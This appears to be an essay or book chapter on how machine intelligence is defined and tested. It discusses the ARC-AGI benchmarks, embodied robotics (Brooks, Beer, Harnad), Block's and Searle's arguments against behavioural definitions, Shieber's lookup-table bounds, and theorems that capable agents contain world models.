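Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's human benchmark because they think it has little to do with how machines become superhuman. Systems can improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulations, without imitating anyone, and tests based on human-level performance may be limited to tasks that people do. But self-play produces unlimited practice, which Chollet wants a measure of intelligence to penalise. Suppose a program masters a game overnight by playing ten million rounds, and a person masters it in a week by playing fifty. The program takes less time, but the person needs far fewer rounds. Goldfeder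 and colleagues refer to both speed and efficiency, but do not specify how to combine them or how to allow for knowledge that the agent already has.

Their definition also relies on a comparison with humans, since an agent must be able to learn to outperform them at any task they can do. It differs from Chollet's by adding tasks outside the human range, but without a definition of "utility", a tester would not know which of those tasks to include.

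### From static puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

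This first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, lasted several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, and the best competition result in 2024 was 53.5 per cent. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) argues that this result showed the field needed a harder one. The new test, also called ARC-AGI-2, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported 24 per cent for the best competition entry and 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model. A year later, four competition teams had passed 85 per cent, with a top score of 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

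The foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although neither ARC nor the code appeared in its instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's next version, which replaces puzzles with small games called environments. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. The agent has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan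 how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the human figure is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Agents earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but cannot use it to make up for levels they fail to finish. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

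Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It sent the others back to their designers. It then ranked the people who had completed each level by the number of actions they used, and took the middle count as the human figure (the higher of the middle two if the number of people was even).

The foundation said at launch that humans could solve 100 per cent of the environments while leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. These figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people in ten finished each game, which was a condition for including the game. The AI figure is an average of squared efficiencies. The gap was still real. The foundation stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just within the limit would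 score about 4 per cent. Scores below 1 per cent therefore mean that the models finished very few levels.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 per cent. The table shows how quickly the percentage scores rose.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
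| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The November scores on the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Results* lists only one score for each model. Fable's 97.7 is presumably from the adapted setup, since it is well above 79.

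The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it retains between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features to preserve a model's reasoning and condense long histories.

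OpenAI had pressed for this change in July. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent in the official setup because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning and condensing older material. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair.

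The adapted setup is better for comparing models with people, but the standard setup is better for comparing models under identical conditions. A person playing one of these games remembers what she has tried and why, and the adapted setup is closer to that. ARC Prize now reports results from the two setups separately. The choice of setup can change the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and trails it on the adapted one.

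### What the high scores measure

The foundation had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 when it matched human efficiency on private games it had never seen. GPT-6 Astra reached that level within six months of the launch, using the adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. That median is a demanding standard if, like the official human figure, it excludes people who didn't finish the level.

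GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. The two leading entries in a 2025 preview competition instead tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58 per cent. Astra's approach is the kind of learning the designers wanted to test, so the result is good evidence that the model can learn a small, unfamiliar world quickly.

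Practice may still have helped, because although the private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, a developer could train it on thousands of invented games in the same format. The competition shows how well a system built for the test can score. In mid-2026 the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, was a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56 per cent.

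A high score on one version of the test has also been a poor guide to performance on the next. In autumn 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. A model that has mastered ARC-AGI-3 might also struggle with a new kind of task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, contain no language and always have a definite way to win. They cover only a small part of what the foundation means by AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

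None of this refutes the definition of intelligence as efficient learning, since a machine can saturate a test of learning because it has become good at learning. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, and Chollet's formula includes more than efficiency in actions. Actions in the game are a rough substitute for experience, and the score doesn't count how much a model thinks between moves. Chollet's main formula also leaves out computing costs, although he suggests other versions could include them. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 each. The human volunteers received about $13 to $16 for each game they tried, and $5 more if they solved it.

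The score also leaves out priors. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models have been trained on vast amounts of text and code before they play these games, and his formula puts any of that knowledge that helps with a game in the denominator. People also bring years of experience, so the designers avoided words and familiar objects. An agent that already knew a lot about games would get the same ARC-AGI-3 score as one that knew almost nothing but needed as few moves. Chollet's formula would rate the second agent as more intelligent.

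## Intelligence as the activity of a body in the world

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has no body, and neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's requires one. Other researchers think this leaves out the most important part of intelligence. They argue that intelligent behaviour arises from a continuous loop in which a body acts on its surroundings and senses what happens, and that studying reasoning alone cannot explain it.

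### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver with Allen Newell, gave the best-known illustration of how much the surroundings contribute to behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines that a friend shown a sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier, a boat among shoals or even a student's search for a proof in geometry.

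An ant's path across a beach is irregular and hard to describe. But the ant knows only roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes, so Simon attributes the path's complexity to the beach. Another small creature with the same home might take a very similar path, and so might a machine with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't cross.

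Simon then made the same claim about people: "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." He limited his discussion to thinking, although he believed the claim held for the whole person, and he counted much of a person's memory as part of the environment. The second qualification weakens the claim a great deal. A doctor who recognises a rare disease draws on years of remembered cases, and she seems simple only if we don't count those cases as part of her. Simon's ant shows how surroundings shape behaviour, but his account of people has little to do with their bodies.

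### Brooks's layered robots

Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, which stand for things in the world. On this view, a perception system describes the world in symbols, and a separate reasoning system works on the description. Brooks (1990) objected in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that the right description depends on the task. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to use boxes to reach some bananas, so the description covers boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description would be useless for deciding whether the bananas were rotten.

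Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that an intelligent system needs sensors and motors that connect it to the physical world, and that typed input and output are not enough. He called this the physical grounding hypothesis. Such a system has little need for a detailed internal model because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the system only has to sense the right things often enough.

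In a traditional robot, many modules had to work together before the robot could do anything. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which linked sensing to action and added a new behaviour. A higher layer could block a lower layer's messages or replace them with its own. Each intervention lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

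- The first layer avoided obstacles. Each sonar echo acted as a force pushing the robot away, and the force fell with the square of the distance. A chair 1 metre to the left would push four times as hard as a wall 2 metres to the right, so Allen would move right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
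- The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction and combined it with the forces from the obstacles. The result replaced the first layer's choice of direction, but the stopping reflex still worked as before.
- The third layer looked for distant places and headed towards them. It overrode the wandering, but Allen still swerved around obstacles, so this layer measured how far the robot had actually travelled and corrected its course.

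To an observer, Allen seemed to cross the room while avoiding the furniture. Its program contained no planned route, and its path depended on the furniture much as the ant's path depended on the beach.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from desks. Its behaviour modules did not send each other messages. One module used a laser to find a can and line the robot up with it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The fingers closed whenever something came between them, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

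However, Herbert was very unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Engineers also found that higher layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, and that his approach, like its rival, relied on hope that its successes would generalise. His robots are good evidence that some purposeful-looking behaviour needs no central plan, but they give little reason to think the same method could produce a mathematician.

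Critics took Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* to mean that a robot should have no internal model at all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* recounts his reply that he had rejected only traditional AI representations and explicit goals, and that a robot could have "partial models of the world". Toto, a robot from his laboratory, built a map in which a separate small process stood for each landmark. Brooks's more moderate position is easier to defend, especially since researchers have proved that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment.

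### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

Brooks also argued from the history of life. By his dates, single-celled life began about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates appeared 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because humans and writing appeared so late, he inferred that language and reasoning are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

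He considered the opposite interpretation, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, so AI researchers could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. The dates are weak evidence for either view. They show the order in which abilities appeared, but evolution has no goal, and language may have appeared late because few animals would have benefited from it.

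The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a similar pattern in machines, known as Moravec's paradox. It is comparatively easy to make computers do things that people find hard, such as playing chess, and very hard to make them do things that small children manage easily, such as seeing and moving around. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that in the early 1970s, programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as first-year university students. When researchers connected computers to cameras and robot arms, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess as well as the top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

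Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they failed to notice because they had nothing better to compare themselves with. He estimated that computers of the time were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement.

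Erdil (2024) states the pattern more cautiously in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, arguing that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and argues that it reflects what AI researchers choose to work on and cannot predict which problems will be hard. For example, tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little research, so nobody counts them.

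Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. The early failures in robotics do not show that machines must master perception before reasoning. Moravec expected the fastest progress to come from robots that acquired abilities in roughly the order animals did, starting with general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. Instead, language models became good at reasoning without first learning to move.

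### Agent and environment as one system

Brooks described the loop between robot and world mainly in words and circuits. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer gave it a mathematical form. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time. If a is the agent's state and e is the environment's, the coupling has this general form:

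da/dt = A(a, S(e))

de/dt = E(e, M(a))

The first equation gives the rate at which the agent's state changes, which depends on that state and on what the agent senses, S(e). The second does the same for the environment, which the agent affects through its movements, M(a). Because each equation includes the states of both the agent and the environment, predicting what the agent will do requires both equations.

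In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer studied a simulated agent that moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it. It has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays that measure distance, and its nervous system has only 14 neurons. Beer left the method for telling the shapes apart to an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied the network's settings and kept changes that improved its score. The best agent scored 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

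This agent first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is underneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The scanning is part of how the agent perceives the shape, so describing the network alone would not fully explain how it does this. The agent mistakenly catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because its body, network and surroundings are all symmetrical and nothing makes it move to one side.

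The mathematics alone is no reason to prefer embodiment over symbols, since a Turing machine is also a dynamical system. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, accepts that the bare idea of a dynamical system is "too weak to serve as a scientific theory ...". The example also ran entirely inside a computer. It supports the claim that behaviour can depend on a loop between agent and environment, but not that the environment must be physical.

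### The Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) proposes adding a body to the imitation game. In his Total Turing Test, a robot must do everything people can do in the real world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a person would do it. The robot need not look human, but it must be able to hold a conversation and to recognise, handle and describe the things it talks about.

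One reason for the change is that people do much more than exchange messages. Another is the symbol-grounding problem of how words get their meaning. Someone who knew no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition would lead only to more unknown words. Harnad argues that some words must connect directly to things a person or robot has sensed and handled.

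He also thought that the philosopher John Searle's argument against the conversational test would fail against a robot. Searle imagined answering messages in Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding the messages. But to do everything a seeing robot does, he would also have to take the place of its cameras, which would mean that he could see.

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine that a machine could talk coherently about the world indefinitely on the basis of "hearsay", without having encountered any objects. Language models have made this much easier to imagine. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, but still denies that it understands. He suggests that very large bodies of text contain regularities that partly make up for its lack of sensory experience. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues instead that language models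 do understand language in an elementary sense, because large amounts of text mirror the world in some way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided.

The success of language models therefore counts more against Harnad's prediction about performance than against his view of meaning. The distinction matters to roboticists too. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), which takes its title from Brooks's paper, accepts that language models have passed Turing's test by many measures but argues that fluent language leaves out something profound.

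An embodied view of intelligence need not take humans as its model. Harnad and Brooks both insist on a body, but only Harnad requires a robot to be indistinguishable from people. Brooks took much of his inspiration from animals, and he thinks it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess.

### What an abstract environment leaves out

Formal measures such as universal intelligence also place an agent in an environment, but the environment can be anything that supplies observations and rewards. Such a description can omit the hard parts of a task. In Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot, the battery has two charge levels and searching for cans is a single action. Herbert had the same job, but it needed 30 infrared sensors and a laser scanner, as well as 15 behaviours just to control its arm. In the textbook version, the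 designer has already solved most of what made Herbert's task difficult.

Brooks argued that the physical world has no substitute, because a designer who describes the world to a program can leave out whatever is inconvenient, while a robot has to cope with poor lighting, slipping wheels and cluttered desks. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. He proposed using real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier.

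Etzioni's proposal avoids the worst of the problem, because nobody designed an operating system to make an AI program look capable. Brooks is right that a simple simulation can hide the hard part of a physical task, but his argument applies only to particular simulations. If a simulation reproduced every relevant detail of an office, a robot's controller would receive the same signals as in the real office, and Brooks gives no reason to discount the skill it learned there.

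### Denning's argument from tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning uses embodiment to argue that human-level AI may be impossible. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027) blames Turing for the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body. According to the publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his main argument begins with the tacit knowledge that people rely on but cannot put into words. It includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. Denning concludes that computers cannot have this knowledge, because it resists encoding and they can use only data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form.

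One of his examples is a violinist who plays beautifully but cannot tell a student how to do it. Another is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to record common sense as a list of facts. Moravec reported in 1991 that its builders expected to need more than 100 million sentences. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says were still too few to make expert systems into real experts.

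Denning is right that a computer needs its information in physical form, but that does not mean people must be able to state the information first. When developers train a neural network, they adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and those numbers can encode patterns that nobody has written down. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", although few could explain the rule, and a language model can learn the same order from text. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a cat, yet programs have learned to do it from examples. Cyc is therefore evidence against writing common sense down one fact at a time, but not against having a machine learn it from examples.

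Denning even says that neural networks will develop a machine form of tacit knowledge that people cannot understand. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that this knowledge could never substitute for human tacit knowledge. Such a reason is harder to find now that language models work at expert level in parts of mathematics and programming. They learned these skills largely from text, with further training by reward. Experts in these fields depend on judgements they find hard to explain, such as which approach to a problem looks promising. The models must have learned either those judgements or a substitute for them.

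Text may still not be enough for every skill. Books contain little about exactly how hard to press a violin bow, and a person could not learn to play from them alone. But a robot can learn from its own sensors and practice. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Swift learned to fly mainly by trial and error in a simulator, without anyone having to put a pilot's skill into words. The researchers corrected the simulator with measurements from real flights.

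Swift is a counterexample to the claim that machines can never acquire expert physical skills that people cannot describe. But it flew one kind of drone around a course it had trained on, so it does not show that machines can acquire all such skills. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen involves far more kinds of objects and movements, and success at racing is little guide to how soon a robot could do it.

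Denning also argues that a robot without a biological body could not grasp what a musician feels while playing. No result in mathematics or drone racing bears on that claim. But a robot that played as well as the best violinists would be human-level at the violin even if it felt nothing, so the lack of feeling would count only against calling it human-like.

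## Whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence or a mind

Some philosophers think a machine could do everything an intelligent person does without being intelligent, because of how it produces that behaviour. Observers could not detect this from the behaviour alone, just as an audience could not tell from the music whether a robot violinist felt anything. If they are right, behaviour can be evidence of intelligence but cannot be what intelligence consists of, and every purely behavioural definition of intelligence fails.

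### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block strengthens the behavioural definition of intelligence before arguing against it. Human judges are unreliable, since they may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a stupid one. The program Eliza did little more than pick out keywords and return stock phrases, yet the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore defines conversational intelligence without a judge, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". A paralysed person, or someone who has decided to act stupid, still has this capacity, so neither is a counterexample.

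He then describes a machine that has the capacity but no intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and in his example a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

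This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knows the trick would treat the games as evidence that Jones is intelligent. Block's objection is that the machine's processing is too elementary, not simply that it borrows. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers.

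The argument also applies beyond conversation. If a robot's sensors, like a digital camera, can deliver only a finite number of different signals, programmers could in principle list a suitable action for every possible sequence of signals.

Block thinks intelligence depends on a machine's internal mechanism, but he does not require that mechanism to be like ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds use quite different mechanisms from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process, a simple search through an enormous memory, does not amount to intelligence. In his view, a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. The main weakness of his position is that he cannot say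 what richer kind of processing intelligence needs. He replies that we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive even if we have no better definition.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle makes the more sweeping claim that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagines sitting in a locked room and answering messages in Chinese, using a rule book that identifies the characters only by their shapes and tells him which ones to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their form alone. Harnad thought this argument would fail against a robot.

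Block's argument applies only to a trivial program, while Searle's applies to every program, including one that copied each step of human thought. Block rejects such a broad conclusion and holds that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

The most common objection to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also contains the rules and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system might understand Chinese although the man does not, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

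This answer assumes that Searle would know if anything inside him understood Chinese, which a defender of the objection can deny. One brain might support two sets of abilities, and only the English-speaking set would have access to Searle's memories and be able to report what he understands. The example is too unfamiliar for intuition to settle which description is right. But it shows that "understanding" can mean more than giving good answers, since Searle plainly lacks something that a Chinese speaker has. That something may be a conscious grasp of meaning, in which case the argument is more about consciousness than intelligence.

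### Whether such a table could exist

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its performance, so one that looks up its actions can score as well as one that works them out. They disagree with Block partly because they use the word "intelligent" differently. Block uses it to mean having thought or reason at all, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals, which is closer to the second sense.

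The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asks whether a lookup table could ever pass a real test. Suppose a judge has 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The machine needs a reply to each of the 1,000 opening remarks, then to each of the 1,000,000 possible pairs of remarks, and so on. By the last turn it needs 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, entries. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so every atom would have to store about ten billion entries. A real judge has far more than 1,000 remarks available. Block himself roughly estimated 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations for an hour's test.

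Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation must be before no lookup table could cover it. He generously estimates that the universe can store 10<sup>200</sup> bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of likely texts roughly doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more likely texts than the universe has bits. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, about 800 words would still be enough.

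The same reasoning applies to a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, which stores 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. A table of that size could hold all the likely texts only up to a length of about nine words, so the model cannot be handling long, unscripted conversations by lookup alone.

A judge hears only a few conversations, however, and a machine might have stored exactly those. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as a sample. Suppose the judge picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75 per cent of them. If it could really handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a good result would be less than

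e<sup>−k/16</sup>

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle most conversations, including ones nobody has tried, and it cannot have stored them all.

Block anticipates the objection about size and replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent simply meant being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, and a machine can be physically impossible without being contradictory. He also considers adding a condition that the machine must not rely on impossibly large searches. But that condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted his point that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence.

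Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that, given some weak assumptions about physics, behaviour can show that a machine meets the extra condition. The two positions are compatible. Block has a good argument against equating intelligence with behaviour, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, and Shieber gives us good reason to think that a machine capable of wide-ranging conversation is not a lookup table. Legg and Hutter can also keep their definition, since they chose it for its usefulness to research, but they have to accept that it would rate some mindless machines highly.

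Shieber's result rules out a table but, as he acknowledges, not every other unintelligent mechanism. Block suggests that combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like Eliza's might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and not listening carefully. The result also depends on the judge asking unpredictable questions. If the judge keeps to subjects that the programmers have prepared for, the transcript looks just as impressive to an outsider but is no evidence of intelligence. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo", and says that the only way to be sure of avoiding one is to ask the questions oneself.

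### What a capable agent must contain

Shieber's argument limits what a capable machine can be, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a capable enough agent must contain a model of how its environment works. This world model gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the model.

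The proof works by offering the agent choices between bets. Suppose a robot lives in a building where a door sticks, and a push opens it 30 per cent of the time. An investigator who does not know this figure can give the robot a choice of two goals. In ten pushes, it can try to have the door open at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to commit to one goal with its first action, for example by switching on a green or red light.

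There is a 38 per cent chance that the door will open at most twice in ten tries, and a 65 per cent chance that it will open at most three times. The robot therefore does best to bet on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switch to "at most r" when r reaches 3. The investigator sees the switch and concludes that the door opens about three times in ten. By asking similar questions about every other action and outcome, the investigator can map the whole building from the robot's choices, without opening the robot or watching the door.

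Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the greatest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the investigator's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticking door, with a failure rate of 0.1, this gives a maximum error of about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models, although those models may still contain little information about rare events.

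The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents broke a condition of the theorem by failing completely at some goals.

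Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below one half. Oddly, Cifuentes defines the goals by what really happens rather than by what the agent observes, so an agent could achieve a goal without knowing it. Once it has placed its bet, it can move at random and do as well as any other agent, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming an investigator can return it to earlier situations.

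Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. The theorem does not apply to the simplest of Brooks's robots. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of the world, and a robot that steers away from a chair by reflex is much like such an agent.

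The theorem does not refute Block either. It holds for any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its design, including a robot that looked up every action in an enormous table. The investigator could recover a model of the building from that robot too, because the programmers would have needed the same information to fill in the table. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. So broad competence requires knowledge of the environment, in the sense of stored information, but the proof does not show whether anything inside the agent resembles thinking.

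### Inferring general intelligence from performance

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that people judge one another's general intelligence by what others can do, without examining their brains, and should judge machines the same way. Applying this standard to existing language models, they require breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that anyone who makes fair comparisons and avoids "anthropocentric biases" will find that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist.

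As Johnson explains, they describe three levels of evidence rather than relying on a single test. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they did not think general intelligence required the third.

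The comparison with people is fair in one respect, since we call colleagues intelligent without examining their brains. But, as with intelligence tests designed for people, the same answers are weaker evidence of other abilities when they come from a machine, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Testing many abilities directly, as Chen and his co-authors recommend, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

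In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that inferring thought from behaviour is circular. He argues that because engineers have built language models to produce the signs people associate with thought, those signs can no longer show that a model is thinking. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but saying that it does know the law is a further claim.

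Salvaggio's objection counts mainly against the lowest level of evidence. A consoling message can sound thoughtful without any thought behind it, and training on human text most directly teaches a system to sound that way. But we can check whether a program runs and whether a solution to a new mathematical problem is correct. Training a system to solve problems and then testing it on new ones is no more circular than teaching a pupil before an exam. Salvaggio accepts much of this for programming, where he says a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

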